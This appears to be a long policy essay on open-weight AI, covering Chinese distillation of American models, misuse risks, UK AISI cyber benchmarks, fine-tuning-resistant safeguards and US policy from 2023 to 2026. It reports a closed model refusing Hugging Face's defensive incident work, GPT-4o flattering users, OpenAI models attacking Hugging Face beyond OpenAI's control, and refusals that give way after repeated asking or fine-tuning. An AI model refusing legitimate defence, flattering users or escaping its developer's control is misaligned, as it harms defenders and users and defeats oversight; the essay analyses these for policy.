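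The number of exchanges differs greatly between developers. DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than one percent of the total, and they could sharpen particular skills but could hardly explain most of what its models can do. Just Security reports separately that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits. Anthropic published its conclusions and described its methods but did not release the account records, so outsiders can't check the conclusions. Anthropic has also long argued for export controls on chips, and it said the campaigns justified them.

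Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that the three firms had not replied to CNN's request for comment. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations either.

Moonshot did answer a later, more specific charge, about its model Kimi K3. After the company announced K3 on 16 July, users shared a screenshot in which the model called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and had used Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business side, had denied a day earlier that K3 came from distillation.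 He credited a new training algorithm, a more efficient way of handling long texts and better information flow between the model's layers. China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to "self-reliance", according to Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers said the evidence for the claim was lacking. It proves little that a model calls itself Claude, since the internet contains many of Claude's answers and any developer that trains on web text will pick some up. Moonshot's denial also rules out less than it appears to. Better architecture helps mainly in pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its general ability, while distillation helps mainly in post-training, which refines particular skills. K3 could have gotten its general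 ability from the work of Moonshot's engineers and some of its coding skill from Claude.

Distillation of American models is in any case widespread in China. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job notices and government documents that show the practice moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, although American developers' terms forbid it.

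All this weakens the case for withholding weights, but not enough to support Zuckerberg's argument. Distilling a closed model takes time and money and, as Amodei wrote for Anthropic, still leaves the follower behind. A rival that downloads the weights has the whole model immediately. If it still wants to distill the model into another, it can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which gives the new model more to learn from than the chosen token alone.

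Closed developers can also make distillation harder, and there are signs that they have. In September Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges, about twelve times its February count, to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. By late November Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source cited in The Business Times. The same safeguards had reportedly slowed Moonshot. These accounts of delays come from a few anonymous people, and Z.ai still released the smaller GLM-5.4 that month.

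A US rule that took effect on 19 November may matter more. It requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that overseas data centres rent to Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects anti-distillation measures to have an effect sooner, because they affect post-training for intermediate releases, and computing limits to affect the pretraining runs behind new flagships. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. A person familiar with its operations said that the interval could double if it lost all its overseas computing power, and expected its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027.

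American weights would be more valuable to Chinese users if Chinese releases slowed. Muse Spark Open gave them almost nothing because Kimi K3 was already available. If Meta published a much stronger model in early 2027 and Kimi K4 did not arrive until the summer, Chinese developers and the PLA would, by the same calculation, gain perhaps six months, as large a gain as any from Llama.

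## Do open weights help attackers more than defenders?

A state with its own AI industry can usually find a substitute for an American model. A fraud gang or a terrorist group cannot train a capable model itself, so it depends much more on what others publish. Researchers have measured how easily such groups could strip the safeguards from a published model, and how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. Nobody has yet measured whether publication helps attackers more than defenders, so the two sides of the debate rely on different assumptions.

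### From forged letters to pandemics

On 6 June 2023, three months after Llama 1 leaked, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model. They led the U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The senators thought Meta should have known that the model would spread, and they saw little sign that the company had prepared for abuse. They argued that the developer of a closed model can update it when people misuse it, while a published model "will always be available to bad actors".

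The senators' main example was a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son and asking for money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused to write it and Llama complied. The senators worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and mentioned neither China nor foreign armies. They accepted much of the case for openness, including that outsiders can find and fix a model's flaws and that open models stop a few large firms from dominating the field. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API instead of publishing its models, and whether it had a policy on when a model becomes too capable to release, but they did not ask it to stop publishing. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science, and quotes experts who called the letter a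 threat to open-source AI.

The forged note is weak evidence of danger, because a fraudster can write one without AI. A model mainly lets one person send thousands of slightly different ones. The senators' warning about images has held up better. They noted that people had used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make pornographic fakes of real people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

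Amodei set out Anthropic's position in July 2026. His second concern, after the risk that an authoritarian state takes the lead in AI, is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He considers open weights potentially riskier than closed ones, whichever country they come from, and expects biology in particular to favour attackers. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, he argues, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compares such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccine within a year of the virus appearing, but making and distributing enough doses took much longer.

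Amodei nevertheless opposes banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a step American officials were reportedly considering. He argued that the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would not affect them and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic is one of those companies, so on this point he argued against its commercial interest.

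The strongest form of the objection combines the senators' point about permanence with Amodei's about severity. Once a developer publishes a model, it cannot stop a determined attacker from removing the model's refusals, detect the removal, or take the model back. If the developer has misjudged what the model can do, anyone who ever wants to misuse it benefits from the mistake. The argument holds even if nearly all users are honest, because the harm from a single engineered pandemic could outweigh a great many ordinary benefits. Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones without the closed provider noticing.

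### The industry's answer

Twenty-five organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published on X on 24 July 2026. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed banning them. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They added that many researchers can examine an open model and improve its safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They also argued that relying on a few closed providers would leave the country dependent on a few points of failure.

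The first list of signatories to the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta did not include OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. Two days earlier, an OpenAI spokesperson had said that China's progress in open-weight models was "not an argument against openness", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Altman welcomed the letter the day it came out, and OpenAI had signed by the next day, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) noted on 26 July that Anthropic had not signed. A day later, Raymond (2026), in *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り*, counted about 50 signatories, now including Google and xAI, and described Anthropic as the only major developer to stay out. A later list on Microsoft's site has more than 200 names, including Amazon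 and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

The companies that signed late gave up little by doing so, because the letter does not commit anyone to publishing anything. OpenAI and Google continued to sell their best models as closed services. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they believe open weights favour defenders.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disputed two claims, that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access *necessarily* helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had made weaker claims than these. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need comparable models, which doesn't imply that defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

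Both sides also say that evidence should decide, but they disagree mainly about who should carry the burden of proof. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", so a developer could publish until someone shows damage. Amodei wants the evidence before release, because a release can't be undone.

### What defenders have gained so far

The signatories' best recent example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI models that were out of OpenAI's control. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed Fable 5, but the model's guardrails could not identify its work as defensive. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against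 premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

In this case a closed developer's models caused the harm, another closed model refused to help, and an open one, GLM-5.2, did the work. But Hugging Face's business depends on hosting open models, and it had signed the letter. GLM-5.2 was useful because it didn't refuse, and it would help an attacker just as readily. A closed provider could also have avoided the problem by vetting Hugging Face in advance, as Anthropic does for some users of its cybersecurity models. The incident is good evidence that badly tuned refusals hurt defenders, but much weaker evidence that publishing weights is the best remedy.

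Other evidence that AI helps defenders does not depend on open weights. Google itself built and ran Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws. According to Bengio and colleagues, it reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

Zhang doubts that openness will favour defenders in cybersecurity. A defender has to guard every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. AI tools are also still too unreliable for defenders to trust in the systems most likely to be attacked, whereas an attacker can usually tolerate a failed attempt. Early polling of experts suggests that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term, but this is informed opinion, and Bengio and colleagues still describe the balance as uncertain.

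The claim that outside scrutiny finds flaws has better support. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Some of that work needs the weights, because an API does not show what happens inside the model. The comparison with open-source software is less convincing for repairs, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code to find and correct a faulty line.

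Outsiders can find flaws in closed models too. In April 2025 they noticed that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. Tse and colleagues point out that popular open models can become points of failure, because every product built on them inherits their weaknesses.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models to judge its marginal risk, which can be written as a difference:

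marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

The second term includes everything attackers could use without the new release, such as search engines, textbooks, open models from other developers, and closed models whose safeguards they can get around. Its size depends heavily on which of these the assessor counts. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to write working malware, and 50 succeed with search engines and textbooks, 80 with existing open models, and 84 with a new open model. The new release then adds 4 successes, though it would seem to add 34 if the assessor ignored existing models. If 82 people would have succeeded by getting around the safeguards of closed models, the release adds only 2.

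Nobody has numbers like these for a real release. Experimenters can compare people who use a model with people who do not, but the effect on volunteers doing a set task may differ from the effect on criminals. Zhang adds that assessors must agree on a baseline for their results to be comparable, and that this is often hard. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can accumulate over successive releases, and critics raised the same problem with OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss.

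Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, focuses on how much risk American open models add in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. He says that closed models can provide much of the same written help with biological weapons, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the US government does to American developers. The second point is strong as long as Chinese models lead among open models. The first leaves out that a closed provider can screen requests and close accounts, which may make the same text much harder to get from its model.

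Frank also doubts that a lack of written information is what stops would-be bioterrorists. They need laboratory access, materials, equipment and practical skill, and they have to get past checks on DNA orders. OpenAI found that its fine-tuned gpt-oss was poor at explaining failed experiments, which supports his view for 2025 models. Amodei fears what more capable models could do, and says testing should settle whether that fear is justified. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The claim that future open models would let an untrained person make a pandemic weapon is therefore still an assumption, though wrongly dismissing it would do great harm.

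### Four to seven months in cybersecurity

There are better measurements for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open models with closed ones. For each open model, the institute looked for closed models that did about equally well and counted the months between their release dates.

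It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, that ranged from novice to expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack on the main network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

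| | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| "The Last Ones" | as far as Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full run on a network | about $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $1.19 |
| Cost per task that both models always solve | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

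AISI concluded that the leading open models trailed by four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The institute regards the longer network figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot follow a long plan. It also thinks its method slightly underestimates the open models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

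DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but this barely slowed the testers because it complied after they asked again a few times. The low prices help a small company's security staff as much as they help a criminal.

The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore measure skill at attacking, not how often an attack on a well-run company would succeed or how much the same models would help that company defend itself.

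AISI says the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models reach the same level without the same safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If the gap had stayed the same, open models would have caught up between August and November, though AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this.

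They seem to have been slower. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open models, but it was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not block exploit writing or offensive operations. Epoch estimated the gap at six to seven months in October, which also gives no sign that it was closing.

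A lag of this length helps defenders much more in some fields than in others. Software companies can often write and distribute a fix within months, although many organisations install fixes late or never. If Amodei is right that biological defences take years, half a year's warning would help very little against biological attacks. AISI tested only hacking and says its results do not carry over to other abilities.

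### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

A developer could publish weights more safely if it could build in a safeguard that attackers cannot train away. Casper and colleagues review attempts to do this, measuring each defence by how many steps of harmful fine-tuning it withstands, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Attackers can undo ordinary safety training, and most methods for making a model forget what it knows, within dozens of steps. Researchers who design special defences often report that these withstand thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams attack the same defences, the best fail after several hundred steps. The sturdier methods also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

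Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, and some filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of further training. One team's filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and much less well for narrow topics or for behaviors such as politeness and refusal. The details of the filter may also matter, since OpenAI's partial filter made little difference to gpt-oss.

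Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A general-purpose assistant can probably do without much of virology, but breaking into a program and securing it require closely related knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate the two. Filtering is the most durable safeguard available, and it works better in biology, where a short lag protects least. It is therefore a reasonable condition for publishing very capable models.

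Even this safeguard has limits. Thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle would be finding suitable training data, and nobody knows how hard that is. A user can also supply the missing material. A model that has to search for it might do worse than one that already has the background, as human novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

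*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research into better ways to make models forget dangerous abilities and into tools for tracing harmful models, because prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public.

### Testing every capable model before release

In Amodei's statement, Anthropic proposes mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The rule would cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country, and would exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Testers would determine whether an open model is more dangerous, without presuming the answer. In July, OpenAI's spokesperson asked for something similar, a national framework under which the United States could evaluate new models quickly.

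Frank fears that such concern will lead to a licensing regime, which he thinks would effectively close all models, or to an outright ban above some level of ability. He would strengthen controls on biological materials directly. This would help against all attackers, including those who use no AI, but Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well such protective measures work against AI-assisted threats. Amodei calls for testing rather than licensing, but does not specify in his statement what should happen to a model that fails. A mandatory test would in effect be a licence if failing it could block a release; otherwise the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

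The same test result is also more serious for an open model, because there is no monitoring or account checks to limit misuse of a dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers who plan to publish a model to act at a lower level of dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues say testers should also fine-tune the model for harm and try other alterations, such as merging it with a second model. No standard procedure exists for these tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

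Testing may also leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model as a service, which let it monitor and restrict users. A developer of open weights with the same uncertain result would have to choose between publishing the model without that control and withholding a model that may be harmless.

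In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, and should widen access in stages as the evidence improves. They conceded in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but thought it would be a mistake to wait for it. They also observed that, because the industry has no common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Their rule suits models that might help someone cause a pandemic, but applying it to every model that might help with fraud would block a lot of useful software to prevent harms that are already common.

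An American rule alone would not cover the strongest open models, which are Chinese. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that Beijing would have to take part. He thinks this is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Z.ai helped write a framework with stricter thresholds for open weights, which slightly supports his view, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 without effective barriers to hacking, which counts against it. Washington would find it hard to ask Chinese developers for such tests because it exempted open-weight models from its own in 2026.

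## How did the US government come to endorse open weights?

The White House left open-weight models out of its 2026 review framework, according to a leaked detail in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. This continued an older policy. Between 2023 and 2025, federal officials studied restrictions on open weights, exempted them from an export rule and finally promoted them, but never stopped an American developer from publishing a model. The Biden administration did not ban open weights in 2024 because it lacked evidence that publishing them did enough harm to justify a ban. In July 2025, the Trump administration backed open models because it wanted other countries to build on American ones.

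### The question Biden asked

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government how they tested the models and protected the weights from theft, but it did not restrict publishing the weights. Biden acknowledged that publication could bring substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, and he told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back.

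The study was about "dual-use foundation models". NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reproduces Biden's definition of these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that can do things that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do them. A model counts even if its developer has built in safeguards. This suits open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

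The size limit works less well. The NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is too small to qualify, beat Llama 2 70B, which does qualify, on several benchmarks. Open image models that people used to make child sexual abuse material were also far below the limit, so a rule based on this definition would have missed one of the best-documented harms.

### Proposals to restrict publication

While the NTIA was reviewing the 332 comments it had received, others were calling for controls. TIME reported in March 2024 that the consulting firm Gladstone AI, in a study for the State Department, had urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violators. The study included a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views, and the government did not adopt the proposal.

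In May 2024 members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced the ENFORCE Act. The Commerce Department can require a licence to export technology that matters to national security, but its regulations generally do not cover technology already published without restrictions. The bill would have given the department explicit power to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security, including open ones. Its main sponsor, the Texas Republican Michael McCaul, argued that American companies might otherwise inadvertently help China's rise.

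The bill would have let the department require export licences, but would not itself have banned open weights. If the department had required them, developers would in practice have needed a licence to publish, because publishing a file worldwide also exports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority that month, but the full House never voted on it.

California's legislature went further in August 2024 and passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Its author, Scott Wiener, had already dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut down copies outside their control, which no publisher of weights could have met. But developers would still have been responsible for a model after someone else had cheaply fine-tuned it, even if they could not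 see the changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Josh Hawley introduced a Senate bill to ban exports of AI technology to China and imports from it. Its broad wording might have covered downloads of open weights in both directions. The Senate did not vote on the bill.

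Congress has passed few AI laws, so these failures are weak evidence that its members favoured open weights. The failures left the decision with the Commerce Department.

### What the NTIA found

The NTIA published its findings on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. It considered only marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, and counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. First, published weights had to be more dangerous than closed ones. Second, they had to be more dangerous than smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines. Third, future releases had to add to the danger from weights already in circulation, since a new restriction cannot recall those. The agency added that it is not wise to publish an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

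The agency found little evidence that could meet all three conditions. It concluded that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. In cybersecurity, it thought open weights might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and other forms of deception. It noted that hackers might not replace tools that already worked.

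The NTIA took the objection about rival states more seriously. Many American open models were better than most closed models made in other countries, so developers in rival states could use them and spend the savings on products or staff. It warned that this could undercut American controls on chip exports, but it did not know how much American weights had helped foreign armies. It also noted that OpenAI had caught hackers linked to foreign governments using ChatGPT, which suggests that such users may choose closed models even when open ones are available.

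Publishing weights also had benefits abroad. A country that could download a good American model might not pay to develop its own, and might make less use of models from rival states. The NTIA thought foreign use of American models could help the United States set international norms for AI, though it cautioned that applications built on American weights would not necessarily uphold democratic values.

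The NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule out a future need for them. It advised the government to monitor the risks and not restrict publication for the time being. It also argued that a ban would make it harder for researchers and regulators to learn about the technology.

The agency's publicity made the study sound like a clearer endorsement than it was. The press release was headlined "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", and the accompanying fact sheet described the recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available. But in the study itself, the agency said that models were changing too fast to tell whether publication did more harm than good. That uncertainty is a good reason not to ban publication, but a much weaker reason to encourage it.

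The agency had considered simply accepting or promoting openness, but did not choose this as its main policy because the government would then have learned less about emerging risks. It did recommend some support alongside the monitoring, such as subsidies. One example was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power and other tools.

### What would have justified a restriction

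The NTIA wanted the government to choose warning signs for each risk and decide in advance how serious they had to become before it would consider acting. The government would then step in if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Possible measures ranged from limits on who could receive the weights to a ban on releasing a model at all, even through an API. Because such limits would heavily burden open developers, the agency wanted significant evidence before the government imposed them. It also warned that they would work poorly unless other countries adopted similar ones.

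An appendix applies this approach to a model that helps someone make a weapon. The table shows the options officials would consider, depending on how much training the person needs and how easily they can get the materials. "Weights" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of the same class, "materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means controls on the services that let customers fine-tune closed models.

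| Source of the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights or materials | materials |
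| Specialist supplier, light regulation | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights or materials | no action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | weights | weights | no action | no action |

The NTIA's table lists restricting weights as an option in 11 of its 16 cases. It is the only option in two, where the law already tightly controls the materials for a weapon but a model would let people with little training make it. The NTIA offered the table as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists, so it did not commit the government to anything. The table still shows roughly when the agency could imagine restricting open weights.

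The NTIA acknowledged that this approach might produce proof of danger too late to act, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. It proposed testing the best closed models, since open ones would probably gain the same abilities within months or years. It called this interval the "policymaking runway".

Epoch found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months up to October 2025, while the NTIA's study had taken nine months. An ability could therefore appear in a closed model and then in an open one before officials had finished one such study. To use the closed model as a warning, the government would have had to choose its thresholds and legal powers in advance, and the NTIA admitted that it did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

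### The January 2025 export rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration imposed a control on weights, but only on closed ones. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, dealt mainly with sales of advanced chips. It also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, and the bureau would normally refuse an application, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception, though not for exports to countries under an arms embargo.

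The bureau's main reason for the rule was the risk of theft. A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, whereas smuggling chips takes time. The bureau also wanted time to understand each new generation of models and develop safeguards for it before the weights spread around the world. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the rule would help keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries while the United States shared its benefits with partner countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule placed no new limits on foreign customers' use of the models through apps and APIs.

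Published weights needed no licence. The bureau said this followed its general practice and cited the NTIA study, but it went further than the NTIA. It stated that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", in a passage quoted by *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the rule. Six months earlier, the NTIA had said that nobody could yet tell whether the benefits were greater. The bureau may have had better information by then, but the study it cited does not support the stronger claim. The word "currently" left room for a different decision later.

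According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations still needed no licence if it was less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as a comparison of training operations, so the licensing threshold would rise whenever someone published a larger open-weight model.

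The starting threshold was about 2.6 times Epoch's estimate for the largest version of Llama 3.1:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁵) ≈ 2.6

If a developer had then published the weights of a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a competitor's closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have needed a licence.

This is reasonable if the aim is to keep rivals from getting something better than they can already download. But as with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models, each release raises the baseline for the next. It also uses training operations to measure ability, although a company can train a better model with less computation than a competitor used for a worse one.

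*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic. A company might have needed a licence to put its weights in a data centre in India, but not to post the same file where anyone in India or China could download it. The objection applies most strongly to the bureau's goal of studying each generation of models before its weights spread, because a developer could have avoided the wait by publishing the weights.

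Even with the exemption, the rule could have reduced the risk of theft by making companies store closed weights more securely abroad. Companies that made their money by selling access to closed models were unlikely to publish the weights just to avoid some paperwork. The exemption mattered more for Meta, which published its best models at the time and would have escaped the control however large those models became.

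### Why the rule's withdrawal changed little for open weights

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 13 May, the bureau announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The bureau told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement, Morrison Foerster reported.

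The bureau said that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with the many countries it had placed in a second tier. These objections were mainly about chips and diplomacy. Dropping the rule removed the licence requirement for closed weights but left developers as free to publish open weights as before. The withdrawal therefore shows that the new administration preferred fewer controls, but it is poor evidence that the administration valued open models.

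Both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted the world to use American AI. In January the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented Biden's rule as a way to make sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Biden's officials hoped to do this by deciding who could buy large numbers of chips, and on what conditions. Trump's officials wanted to sell more American technology abroad, and open models suited that plan well because foreign users could adopt them without signing a contract.

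### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration explicitly endorsed open weights in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. The plan's section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI gives three domestic reasons: start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed supplier, businesses and government agencies can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments.

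America's AI Action Plan argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It calls for the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values", but does not explain how setting a standard would give the country power. The most likely way is commercial, through later sales of American services, as with gpt-oss. But anyone who has downloaded an open model can replace it with another, so it ties users to its country of origin much less firmly than a closed service does.

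DeepSeek had also made the argument more urgent. When the NTIA wrote its study, American open models led most foreign ones, and the main worry was that rivals would use them. By July 2025 the best open models were Chinese. An American ban would have made developers in Brazil or Indonesia who wanted to build on an open model more likely to use a Chinese one. This is a good argument against the US acting alone, but it does not address the danger to everyone if any country publishes a model that can help make a pandemic weapon.

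The plan recommends several measures for open models:

- The government should help create a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy what they need without signing long contracts with the largest cloud companies.
- Agencies should work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the NAIRR pilot, and prepare the programme to run permanently.
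- The White House science office should publish a new national strategy for AI research.
- The NTIA should bring interested groups together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

These modest measures neither pay large developers to publish their weights nor require them to do so, and the AI Action Plan states that the choice between open and closed is "fundamentally up to the developer". The NAIRR pilot had begun under Biden, and in 2024 the NTIA had suggested using it to support open models. The main change was in the declared purpose. Agencies were now instructed to encourage open models, whereas a year earlier the official advice had been to monitor them and keep the option of restricting them.

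The plan probably had little effect on gpt-oss, the first large release that followed. OpenAI published the model 13 days later, but it had been rethinking its closed strategy since January and had begun the safety tests before the plan came out. The government's support for open weights may have made the release easier to defend in Washington.

In the same plan, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate advanced models for national-security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. It also wanted to require institutions with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers. The DNA requirement resembles one of the NTIA's options, which was to control the materials without restricting the weights.

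But the plan did not set a level of danger, based on such tests, at which the government would stop encouraging developers to publish weights. No agency had published the thresholds that the NTIA had asked for a year earlier, either. OpenAI had just treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Under the NTIA's approach, that was an early warning that should have led officials to ask what would happen when open models caught up.

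## Why did Washington restrict two closed models in 2026 and exempt open ones from testing?

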